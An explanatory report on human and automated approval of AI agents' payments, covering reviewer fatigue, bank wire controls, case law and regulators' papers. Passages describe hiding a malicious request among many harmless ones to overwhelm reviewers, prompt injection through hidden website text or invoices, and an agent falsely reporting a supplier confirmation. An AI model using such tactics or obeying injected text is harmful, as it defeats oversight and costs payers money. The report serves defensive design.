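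Confidence is a poor guide in programming too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a hidden defect and sometimes a visible failure. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. For a payment, the equivalent would be checking that the invoice has a logo and an invoice number when the fraud is in the account number.

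Supervision can help, however. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms and misleading defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent, mainly because they stopped it whenever it did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page, so an approver who follows the agent closely may notice a strange step but miss a warning beside it.

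Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn that the drug interacts with another. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 such alerts on 92,272 orders in one hospital, where doctors overrode 92% of the alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates of 49% to 96% across healthcare systems.

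A high override rate can be reasonable if most alerts are useless. The same review reports that staff at one academic medical centre received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later judged clinically insignificant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, leading doctors to dismiss important alerts too. High override rates aren't universal. In a sample of 46,212 alerts from Saudi Arabia, *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* found that doctors accepted 71% to 78%. The most common alerts there concerned excessive single doses and major interactions, which may be why doctors took them seriously.

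### What happens when the number of requests doubles

Suppose an employee has six hours a day to review 60 payment requests, or six minutes for each. Reading a request takes two minutes, which leaves four to compare the invoice with the purchase order, look up the supplier's account and ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived.

| Requests per day | Minutes for each | Minutes left for evidence |
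|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 4 |
| 120 | 3 | 1 |
| 180 | 2 | 0 |

When the volume doubles, the time per request halves, but the time for looking at evidence falls by three-quarters. At 180 requests, the employee has time only to read what the agent wrote. The log looks the same at every volume because each entry records an approval by a named person.

An employee who insists on spending six minutes on each request will finish 60 of the 120 that arrive each day and have a backlog of 300 after five days. Suppliers will complain, and somebody will ask why the reviews take so long. A company that doubles its agent's workload therefore has to double the reviewers' hours or send them a smaller share of the requests.

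*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of them skipped review. Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse in roughly this way, but they were far from perfect even when fresh.

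The model also illustrates how an attacker who can make an agent produce 50 harmless requests can hide a malicious one behind them. When 88% of the routine requests went to the simulated reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When 26% did, it failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless requests. A company can make the attack harder by limiting how many requests one agent or customer can put in the queue.

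### Five remedies compared

The most direct remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes code that first blocks what the company never allows, then allows low-risk actions, and sends only the rest to a person. If that cuts 120 requests to 20, the employee has 18 minutes for each. The academic medical centre similarly redesigned its alerts, cutting their number by 75%, and staff accepted the new ones more readily.

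The risk then lies in the rules that decide which actions can proceed without approval. Users who are tired of approval prompts write rules that are too permissive. Anthropic reports that 43% of people who use Claude Code from the command line had created rules that in practice let the agent run almost anything, such as one allowing any Python command. The company using the agent should write the rules, and people who find the prompts annoying shouldn't be able to loosen them.

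A company can also ask a person to approve a whole plan rather than a single step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but people do seem to engage more with a plan. Approving a plan to pay this week's invoices doesn't settle the amounts and accounts, so the gate still has to check each payment.

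Reviewing only a sample of requests gives the reviewer more time for each one but lets the rest through unchecked. An employee who examines a random 12 of 120 payments has half an hour for each and will stop at most about 10% of the mistakes. That may be enough to measure the error rate on small purchases, but it is far too little protection for $250,000 wires.

Batch limits address a different weakness, the button that approves 40 payments at once. The company can cap how many payments one approval covers and how many one person may approve in a day. Any excess goes to a colleague or waits until the next day. Anthropic's figures suggest stopping well before 50 decisions in a session, though the right number for payments is unknown. A cap preserves the reviewer's time, but it creates a queue and doesn't improve the evidence on the screen.

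A second automated reviewer doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 commands would still have passed. But Huyut's automated reviewer, a second copy of the agent's own model, did much worse. Even after Anthropic strengthened its reviewer, Apollo Research, a safety firm, got 7% of its invented cases past it.

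A delay before release gives people time to notice a mistake if somebody looks again. Citibank found its error about 15 hours after the money left. If the bank had held the payment overnight and run its morning comparison on pending payments, it could have cancelled the transfer without having to ask lenders to return the money. Delays suit large payments that aren't urgent. They don't reduce the reviewer's work, and the gate has to recheck the facts before release because they may have changed since the approval.

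For most companies, the sensible approach is to check actions with code first, then with an automated reviewer that uses a different model from the agent's, and to send the few that remain to a person. Delaying the largest payments is also worthwhile. The company should test both the software and the person by planting false requests. Stopping all of 30 planted requests is reasonable evidence that a reviewer catches more than 90% of mistakes of that kind.

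### Whether a person should approve every irreversible action

IMDA's position is that people should approve irreversible actions. One argument for this is that a person may notice something that no rule covers. Another is that somebody should be responsible for deciding to take a step that can't be undone. Szpruch and colleagues object that agents act too fast for such approval to be more than nominal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts much of the blame on design, arguing that developers measure agents by speed and accuracy and expect users to pursue their own goal while judging every step the agent takes. On this view, developers should respond to the failure of today's approval prompts by building better ones.

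Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. However, for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

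These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates. An agent that only pays suppliers probably falls into neither group.

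There is strong evidence against sending a busy user a stream of prompts in the middle of other work and counting each click as a check. The case against having a person review a few large payments a day, with separate evidence and enough time, is much weaker because none of these experiments tested that. Anthropic argues for replacing most prompts but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. However, the Citibank payment shows that keeping the number of reviews low is not enough on its own.

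*When Agents Act Unwatched* distinguishes between controls that exist on paper, controls that people can see operating, and controls that change outcomes. A log full of approvals is evidence only that the procedure ran. To show that the approver makes a difference, the company needs examples of refusals that proved correct, or of bad requests planted as a test that the approver stopped.

A company should require a person's approval for irreversible actions if it can provide the conditions for a real review, and it can check this beforehand. If its agent makes 400 irreversible payments a day and each review takes six minutes, the company needs seven people who each review for six hours a day. A company that won't pay for seven reviewers should lower the agent's limits or rely on automated checks that it has tested, and it shouldn't list human approval among its controls.

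## How banks control wires and automated payments

A wire is a payment order that one bank sends to another, usually for a large sum and same-day settlement. After decades of experience with wires that went wrong, banks and their business customers use a series of checks rather than a single approval. Each check catches some errors and frauds and misses others.

Suppose a company owes a supplier $250,000 for a machine. A thief breaks into the supplier's email account and sends the company a new bank account number from the supplier's usual address.

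### A $250,000 wire, step by step

A clerk prepares the wire by entering the payee, account, amount and purpose in the bank's online system. Most companies save regular payees as templates, which prevents typing errors in account numbers. A clerk who compares the invoice with the purchase order will also catch a wrong price or a bill for goods nobody ordered. But if the clerk believes the email and updates the template, this wire and every later one to the supplier will go to the thief.

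Under dual control, a wire waits until a second employee releases it with a separate login. This stops a dishonest clerk who works alone and a thief who has stolen only one password. The second employee may also notice an extra zero. Dual control doesn't catch a mistake that both employees share, as happened with the Citibank payment to Revlon's lenders, and it fails if one person can obtain both logins. An administrator who can create users could create a fake approver, so adding a user should also require two people. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a UK test scenario of this kind, in which an attacker uses AI agents to get around a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and use them to make unauthorised payments.

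A callback is a phone call to confirm details, placed to a number the caller already had. The company calls the supplier to confirm a new account number, and the bank calls the company to confirm a wire. The call to the supplier catches the false email, provided the phone number comes from the contract and not from the email. It doesn't stop a thief who has stolen the company's logins, because the thief can send a wire without making that call. The bank's call catches a wire sent with stolen logins but not the false email, since an employee who believes the email will tell the bank that the wire is genuine. The company should call the supplier before the second employee releases the wire, so that the approver can see who called, on which number and who answered.

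Checking a payment request by phone is safer when the person checking places the call. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video meeting in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Imitating a voice or face helps a thief much less if the victim hangs up and dials a number from the company directory. A callback can still fail if somebody changed the number on file beforehand, so a new phone number deserves as much suspicion as a new account number.

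Some banks can also check whether the name on the order matches the account holder's. UK banks call this Confirmation of Payee. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check before a euro transfer, though businesses can opt out when they submit payments in batches. In the example, the check would probably show that the new account does not belong to the supplier. It would miss a thief who opened an account under a nearly identical name, or whose email claimed that another firm now collects the supplier's payments.

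The US has no name check that covers every bank. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on wires, generally lets the payee's bank rely on the account number even if the name on the order belongs to someone else, unless the bank knows the two conflict. A US company therefore can't assume it's protected because it put the right name on a wire.

Sanctions screening compares the payee and the banks involved with lists of people and organisations the company may not legally pay. It isn't a fraud check, so a thief who isn't on the lists will pass. Searching for names also misses some illegal payments, because US sanctions cover any company that blocked persons together own by 50% or more, even if no list names it. Screening also produces many false alarms, which somebody has to resolve by comparing addresses, dates of birth and owners.

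The bank also checks the wire against limits for the user, the account and the day. Limits catch a misplaced zero and cap what a thief can take, but they can't distinguish a genuine $250,000 wire from a fraudulent one. They also have to fit the business, since a company that never sends more than $300,000 a day gets little protection from a $5 million daily limit. Many banks add software that scores each payment by how far it departs from the customer's habits, for example because the payee is new or the login comes from an unfamiliar computer.

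If the wire passes, the bank checks that the account holds enough money and releases the order into a payment network such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire. After that, the sender's bank normally can't stop the payment by itself, so every check meant to prevent a loss has to finish before the release.

Fedwire settles each payment individually and finally. The money comes back if the payee's account has closed, but otherwise settlement shows only that the money reached the account listed on the order. A company that discovers a fraud an hour later has to ask other banks for help, and the thief may already have moved the money. Under Article 4A, once the payee's bank has accepted a payment, it can agree to cancel it only for a few reasons, such as a duplicate, an excessive amount or an order nobody authorised.

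Reconciliation the next morning will reveal a duplicate wire or one that nobody at the company ordered. It won't reveal that the false email redirected a payment, because the bank paid the account in the company's records. The company will probably find out when the supplier asks for its money. Most of the steps compare the wire with the company's records, which already contain the false account details. Only the call to the supplier and, where it exists, the name check use information from outside the company.

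US law sets deadlines for this last step. A company can lose the interest on its refund if it doesn't report an unauthorised wire within a reasonable time, which is at most 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment. After a year, the company can no longer object to the payment.

### Payments that nobody approves one at a time

Banks also make millions of payments that no person approves individually. They can do this because the customer has agreed in advance to a mandate, which authorizes payments within stated limits.

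The simplest case is a standing order, under which the bank pays a fixed amount to the same account on fixed dates, such as $6,000 in rent on the first of each month. The bank doesn't have to judge each payment. If someone tries to change the payee or the amount, the bank treats the change as a new instruction and authenticates the customer again. But the order continues even after the reason for it has gone, so a company that moves out in June and forgets to cancel will still pay rent in July.

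Under a direct debit, the payee asks for the money and the amount can vary, as when an electricity company collects what a customer owes each month. The bank usually can't tell whether the bill is right, so the protections for payers are notice beforehand and a refund afterwards. In the EU's main direct debit scheme, the payee normally gives 14 days' notice, though the parties can agree on less. A payer can get the money back within eight weeks without giving a reason, and within 13 months if there was no valid mandate. The UK's Direct Debit Guarantee promises a full and immediate refund from the bank after an error.

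These refunds work because the payee's bank has admitted the payee to the scheme, knows the payee's identity and has to return the money first, even if it can't recover it from the payee. A wire to a thief's account doesn't have these protections, so refund rights aren't a good reason to let an agent send wires without checks.

The EU also has a direct debit scheme for businesses only, in which the payer has no right to a refund for authorised payments. Instead, the payer confirms the mandate with its bank, which checks each collection against that mandate before paying. US companies can get a similar check by giving their bank a list of approved billers with a maximum amount for each. This is useful because the bank generally has only two banking days to return an unauthorised debit from a business account.

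India puts a notice and an amount limit in front of each recurring card payment. The process works as follows:

1. The customer registers the mandate with an extra authentication step, usually a one-time code, and sets an end date. If the amount varies, the customer also sets a maximum.
2. At least 24 hours before each charge, the card issuer sends a notice with the merchant's name, the amount and the date. The customer can refuse that charge or cancel the mandate.
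3. If the charge is within the regulatory limit, it goes through without further authentication. A larger charge needs a fresh code.
4. The issuer sends another notice after the charge.

The Reserve Bank of India started with a limit of 2,000 rupees in 2019 and raised it to 15,000 rupees, less than $200, in June 2022. In December 2023 it set a higher limit of 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The limits have changed often enough that anyone building on them should check the latest circular. In 2024 the bank also dropped the advance notice for automatic top-ups of road-toll accounts, which happen when the balance runs low and so can't be predicted a day ahead.

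Under the Indian rules, a charge can't exceed the maximum in the mandate, even if the customer never reads the notice. Notices alone would protect customers less, because someone who receives dozens of them will probably read them no more carefully than approval prompts.

A company can use the same structure for its own agent. Suppose its hosting provider charges between $8,200 and $8,900 a month. A mandate could let the gate pay that provider's existing account once a month, up to $9,000, until December, with a notice to the finance manager the day before each payment. The agent would only have to submit the invoice. A second payment in the same month, or a payment to a new account, would fall outside the mandate and go through the full set of checks.

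A standing order is safe without an approver mainly because it fixes the payee, the amount and the date, leaving the software nothing to choose. A mandate for "approved suppliers, up to $5,000" protects much less, because the agent still chooses all three within those limits. Each detail that a mandate fixes reduces how much the company has to rely on the agent's judgement.

### When a US business has to bear an unauthorised wire

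Article 4A determines who loses the money when a thief sends a wire in a company's name. It covers wires and other transfers in which a business instructs its bank to pay. A separate law governs most electronic payments by consumers.

The bank starts with the loss. If the customer neither authorised the order nor is bound by it under the law of agency, the bank has to refund the money with interest. The loss moves to the customer if three conditions hold:

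1. The bank and the customer agreed that the bank would verify orders by a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a separate device.
2. The procedure was a "commercially reasonable" way to protect against unauthorised orders.
3. The bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instructions from the customer.

Even then, the customer can recover the money if it proves that the thief did not get in through its staff or systems. This rarely helps, because thieves often steal the password from the customer's computer.

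Whether a procedure is commercially reasonable is a question of law, so a judge decides it. The judge considers the customer's wishes, what the bank knew about the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments, which other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use. A procedure also counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by any order that passed it, authorised or not.

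*Patco v. People's United* (2012) shows how a bank can fail this test. Patco, a building firm in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay wages. It sent those payments on Fridays from one office, and the largest had been under $37,000. In May 2009, thieves who had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions sent six payments within about a week, totaling $588,851, to people Patco had never paid. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, leaving a loss of $345,444.

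The bank's software gave the first fraudulent payment a risk score of 790, when Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214. Nobody at the bank reviewed the score or called the company. The bank had also lowered the threshold above which customers had to answer security questions from $100,000 to $1, which gave keystroke-logging malware a chance to capture the answers every time a customer paid someone.

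The First Circuit appeals court held that the bank's failures, taken together, made the procedure commercially unreasonable. The bank had made the answers easier to steal, knew that keystroke-recording software was a growing threat, and neither reviewed suspicious payments nor used an alternative such as a device that generates a new code each time. The court overturned the trial judge's ruling for the bank but did not order the bank to pay. The bank settled later that year for the full loss plus interest.

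In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the customer, a Missouri firm that held money for property sales, lost its case. In March 2010, malware infected one of Choice's computers, and a thief used an employee's login to wire $440,000 to an account in Cyprus. BancorpSouth offered its online customers passwords, recognition of the customer's computer, daily limits and dual control. Choice had set no limit and had twice declined dual control, signing a waiver that warned of the risk. It argued that dual control didn't suit an office where one of the two authorised employees was often alone.

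The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument. It found that dual control would have been a reasonable procedure for Choice, so the firm was bound by the weaker one it had chosen instead. The court also found that the bank didn't need to have employees look for unusual wires, because the agreed procedure didn't require it. BancorpSouth had followed that procedure, so Choice bore the $440,000 loss.

The facts of the two cases differ, which explains why the decisions may seem to conflict on manual review. Patco's bank ignored a risk score that flagged the payments, and Patco had not refused any stronger control. BancorpSouth had offered its customer a control that would probably have stopped the thief, who had only one employee's login.

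A bank can be liable for a fraudulent wire even if its security procedure is reasonable. In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica* (2011), thieves sent more than 90 wires in a few hours from the account of a firm that had made two in the previous two years. A federal trial court in Michigan held that Comerica hadn't shown it acted in good faith, which under Article 4A includes observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. The bank had to bear the loss of about $560,000.

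*Choice Escrow* is the most practical warning for a company that wants its agent to send wires. An agent can't send wires unattended if a second person has to release each one, so someone at the company will be tempted to ask the bank to turn off dual control. The company would probably have to sign a waiver like Choice's. If a thief later obtained the agent's login, the company would find it very hard to recover its money.

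*Patco* suggests that the company should also tell its bank about the agent, because whether a security procedure is reasonable depends partly on the circumstances the bank knows. A bank that believes two clerks enter ten wires a week can't choose a suitable procedure for a program that may enter 200. Many states have adopted 2022 amendments under which accepting an order merely because it came from a known internet address doesn't count as a security procedure. An agent's fixed address may therefore be useful only as an extra check.

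If a malicious invoice tricks the agent into paying a thief, the company could argue that it never authorised the payment. It is unclear how courts will apply agency law, which developed for people, to software that chooses its own payments. But the company gave the agent its login and told it to pay suppliers, and the order would have passed the agreed procedure. A prudent company would assume that it bears the loss.

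Article 4A has a separate rule for ordinary mistakes, such as a duplicate order or an excessive amount. A company and its bank can agree on a procedure for detecting these errors. If the company follows the procedure but the bank doesn't, the company can avoid paying for an error the bank would have caught by following it. Without such an agreement, the company generally bears the loss from its own mistakes, so a company using an AI agent should ask its bank to agree in writing to reject orders that repeat an earlier reference.

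### What financial supervisors say about a firm's own agents

Supervisors have published several documents on AI agents in financial firms since late 2025. None of those discussed here sets binding rules for an agent's payments, but they could still matter in court. In both *Patco* and *Choice Escrow*, the judges measured the bank's procedure partly against US regulators' 2005 guidance on online banking. Once enough banks adopt a recommended control for agents, a judge could treat it as a procedure in general use.

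US model-risk guidance is the least specific of them. The three federal banking agencies revised it on 17 April 2026, and it excludes agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the stated reason, which is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text replaces the main guidance of 2011 and should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

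A bank's payment agent is still subject to supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the tools excluded from the guidance must still meet the risk-management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. Even for the models it covers, the guidance contains no enforceable standards, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The agencies will criticize a bank only where poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They plan to ask the industry for information about AI models, including agents.

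As a result, the guidance usually covers the statistical model that scores a wire for fraud, but it doesn't cover the agent that prepared the wire. A bank could reasonably apply the same practices to both, such as keeping an inventory, testing before use and having someone other than the developers challenge the results.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its concerns include agents acting beyond what the user intended and accidentally using or disclosing sensitive information. FINRA encourages firms to build supervision specifically for agents, according to Deschamps Marquis's *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*. FINRA describes the report as a resource to help firms strengthen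 their compliance programmes. A brokerage's firmer obligation comes from existing rules, which already require it to supervise its business whatever tools it uses.

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), together with banks and financial technology companies, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It covers agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments or submitting trades (Fintech News Singapore). SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision by an agent and its execution, so no action takes effect until the agent has declared it and the firm's systems have authorised and assessed it (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore*, 2026). The framework also covers when to involve a person and what to record at each decision.

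This is close to mediated execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that it is used because agents act faster than people can practically intervene. As with any gate, the firm also has to keep the bank credential away from the agent.

According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS says industry members have applied SAFR to several uses, including payments and treasury operations in which agents make routine transactions within set mandates. This shows that firms can apply the framework to real work, but it doesn't show how many bad payments the framework stops.

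SAFR is an industry paper, although it carries the regulator's name. Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations, and that it doesn't anticipate what future guidance will require. A vendor that advertises its product as "compliant with MAS rules" because it follows SAFR therefore overstates its compliance. MAS's expectations appear in its separate draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management of November 2025, which also cover agents. The consultation on that draft closed on 31 January 2026 (Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*).

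The FSB's consultation report of June 2026 contains the most direct advice on payments. It sets out 12 practices for financial firms, including human oversight suited to the risk and autonomy of each use of AI. For agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' money, it lists three controls:

- approval by a person, or by two, above a certain value
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment
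- an audit trail of the agent's transactions

The second control is stricter than a software gate because it puts a person between the agent and every payment. A firm with too many payments for that could use a tested gate instead. The consultation report leaves room for this choice, since it describes the practices as a menu that firms should apply in proportion to the risk. FSB (2026) also says in its press release that the practices are not an international standard.

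Because approval can become a formality, the draft also suggests that firms reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. A bank could combine these measures with the planted requests described earlier.

The FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

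The final report also no longer suggests that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls to them. It says instead that firms should recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An agent's behaviour can also change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Dropping the suggestion is sensible, because several of the controls on a wire depend on how human employees behave.

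### Which bank controls still work when an agent prepares the payment

Controls that compare a payment with a list, a number or another institution's record work equally well whether a person or an AI agent prepared the payment. Other controls need changes because they were designed for payments prepared by people.

| Control | With an agent as preparer |
|---|---|
| Payee lists, amount limits and mandates | Unchanged, but the agent must not be able to edit them |
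| Sanctions screening | Unchanged, but a person or separate system should clear possible matches |
| Account-name check | A clear mismatch should stop the payment; a close match needs a person |
| Settlement status and reconciliation | Unchanged, but needed more often if the volume grows |
| Dual control | Needs a human or a genuinely different system as the second party |
| Callback to the supplier | Someone outside the agent must place the call |
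| One-time codes and security questions | Lose their purpose if the agent can read the codes or knows the answers |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Needs a new baseline |

Dual control is the easiest control to weaken without noticing. Suppose an employee tells the agent to prepare a wire, the agent enters it under its own login, and the same employee releases it under hers. The bank's system records two users and permits the payment, although one person controlled it throughout. The rule against approving a request you helped prepare must therefore cover anyone who instructs or configures the agent. The agent also needs its own identity, as the FSB's consultation report recommends. If it works under a clerk's login, the records won't show which wires the clerk prepared and which the agent did.

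Dual control also relies on fear of punishment. A clerk who wants to steal has to persuade a colleague to join in, and both risk prison. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose. Banks also use training, background checks and compulsory holidays, which expose frauds that need the thief's constant attention. None of these has a direct equivalent for agents.

A callback to confirm a supplier's new account number can fail if an agent arranges it. The agent may take the phone number from the same fraudulent email as the account number, and then report that the supplier confirmed the change. The employee who makes the call should get the phone number from the supplier file, which the agent cannot edit, and record the result where the gate can read it.

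One-time codes prove that whoever sends an order also has a particular phone or device. If a company forwards the codes to its agent's mailbox so the agent can work at night, a thief who takes over the agent gets both the password and the code. A machine credential held by the gate is better, with a separate human login for payments that need a person's approval.

Monitoring is harder to fix. The thieves' payments from Patco's account stood out because the company paid wages on Fridays from one office. An agent may pay at 3 a.m., in bursts and from a cloud provider's computers, so the bank's software may flag all of its payments at first and hardly any once it has adjusted. The company can make the pattern regular again, for example by letting the agent pay only between 10 a.m. and noon, from one network address and from a separate account that holds two days' worth of payments. A wire at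 3 a.m. would then be suspicious again, and a thief who got past every other check could take only what was in that account.

The clerk's doubts are also a control, although no procedure mentions them. A clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may find it odd that it changed banks in the week of its largest invoice, and may phone before entering the payment. The company loses that check when it replaces the clerk with an agent, and it may not notice because the bank's controls all remain in place. It should ask its clerks what makes them stop and phone, then have the gate check for those signs. In this example, it would be enough for the gate to hold all payments to a supplier after any change to its bank details until someone has called the supplier's old phone number.

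## Letting a customer's AI agent pay, and who bears the loss

A consumer who lets an AI agent pay has stronger legal protection than a company that sends wire transfers. But most of that protection was designed for payments made by thieves, and it is poorly suited to cases where an agent the consumer chose spends too much. Who bears the loss also depends on the payment method and the country.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to book a return flight from Chicago to Lisbon for no more than $600. The agent misreads a fare and buys a $940 ticket. Nobody has committed fraud, and the airline will honor the ticket. The customer, her bank, the airline or the company that provides the agent has to cover the extra $340.

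### A debit card or bank login in the US

Regulation E governs electronic payments from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. It limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised payment, for example to $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days. The customer therefore wants the $940 to count as unauthorised.

The definition covers payments that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit, according to the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the rule in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It excludes payments made by someone to whom the consumer gave her "access device", unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Access devices include debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a payment from the account, according to *Comment for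 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, so a bank login would probably count.

The customer gave the agent her debit card details, so she will probably bear the loss. Under CFPB (2016), a consumer whose family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them is "fully liable" until she notifies the bank. SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* gives the example of a friend who offers to fetch one ingredient for dinner and buys a few extra things. The $600 limit doesn't help the customer against her bank because she told only the agent about it. She also benefits from the ticket.

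The customer might argue that she didn't give her card to a "person", because the agent is software. The text of Regulation E on Lexaris defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI model is neither. But the definition of an unauthorised payment also uses the word "person". If the agent is only a tool, she made the payment herself. If the "person" is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company her card. She loses on both readings, though a court might find another. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

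Notifying the bank protects the customer against the agent's later payments, but deleting the agent's app doesn't notify the bank. If she calls the bank on Tuesday and the agent books a $300 hotel room on Wednesday, she has a good claim to get the $300 back, provided she doesn't use the room.

### A credit card in the US

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit, as America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* explains. Actual authority is what the customer allowed, in this case spending up to $600. Apparent authority is what an outsider could reasonably believe she had allowed, based on her own conduct. An airline that receives valid card details has no reason to suspect a $600 limit.

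Under CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, state or other applicable law determines whether someone has authority to use a cardholder's card. But a cardholder who gives someone a card and some authority to use it is liable when that person exceeds that authority, until the cardholder notifies the card issuer.

The Second Circuit decided a similar case about a human agent in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for its executives' flights, and he also charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The company had to pay because giving him the card had led the fuel sellers to believe he could use it. A later case, *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (Justia), cites *Towers* and confirms that the $50 limit doesn't cover charges made with apparent authority.

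A cardholder can also create apparent authority by not reading her statements. In an opinion on FindLaw, the D.C. Circuit held that a company had given an employee apparent authority to use its American Express card by continuing to pay the monthly bills without objecting, even though she had neither actual nor implied authority. A customer who ignores small overspends by her AI agent may therefore find it harder to dispute later ones.

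These cases suggest that the customer would be in a stronger position if the payment request itself contained the $600 limit, because the airline and the card issuer could then hardly claim to have believed that she had allowed $940. This is an inference from cases about people, however, and a court might not apply it to software.

A credit card also gives her the right to dispute goods or services that she didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, this gives consumers more room to back out of an agent's purchase, usually at the merchant's expense. That right probably won't help with the $940 ticket, because the airline delivered what the agent ordered. Her quickest remedy may be to cancel the ticket, which doesn't depend on payment law. US rules require airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or a penalty-free cancellation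 within 24 hours on bookings made at least a week before departure. If she reads the confirmation email the same evening, she can probably get the whole $940 back.

The customer has a much better claim if a fraudster hijacks the agent. Suppose hidden text on a travel website tricks the agent into paying $940 to a fake airline. Under the CFPB's credit card commentary, unauthorised use includes a transaction that someone started through fraud. Here the thief had no authority and the customer got no ticket. But the issuer could reply that she gave her card to an agent that was easy to fool, so neither side can be sure of winning.

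### Strong customer authentication in the EU and UK

EU and UK banks must apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. She supplies two independent elements from three categories: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). For online payments, the bank must also tell her the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code works only for that payment's amount and payee, a requirement called dynamic linking.

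Suppose the customer has a European bank and approves a $600 payment to the airline on her phone. If the agent then tries to pay $940, the approval code doesn't match the new amount, and the bank has to show her that amount and ask her to approve it. The rule prevents the overspend, but it also prevents the agent from buying a cheap fare at 3 a.m. unless she is awake to approve it.

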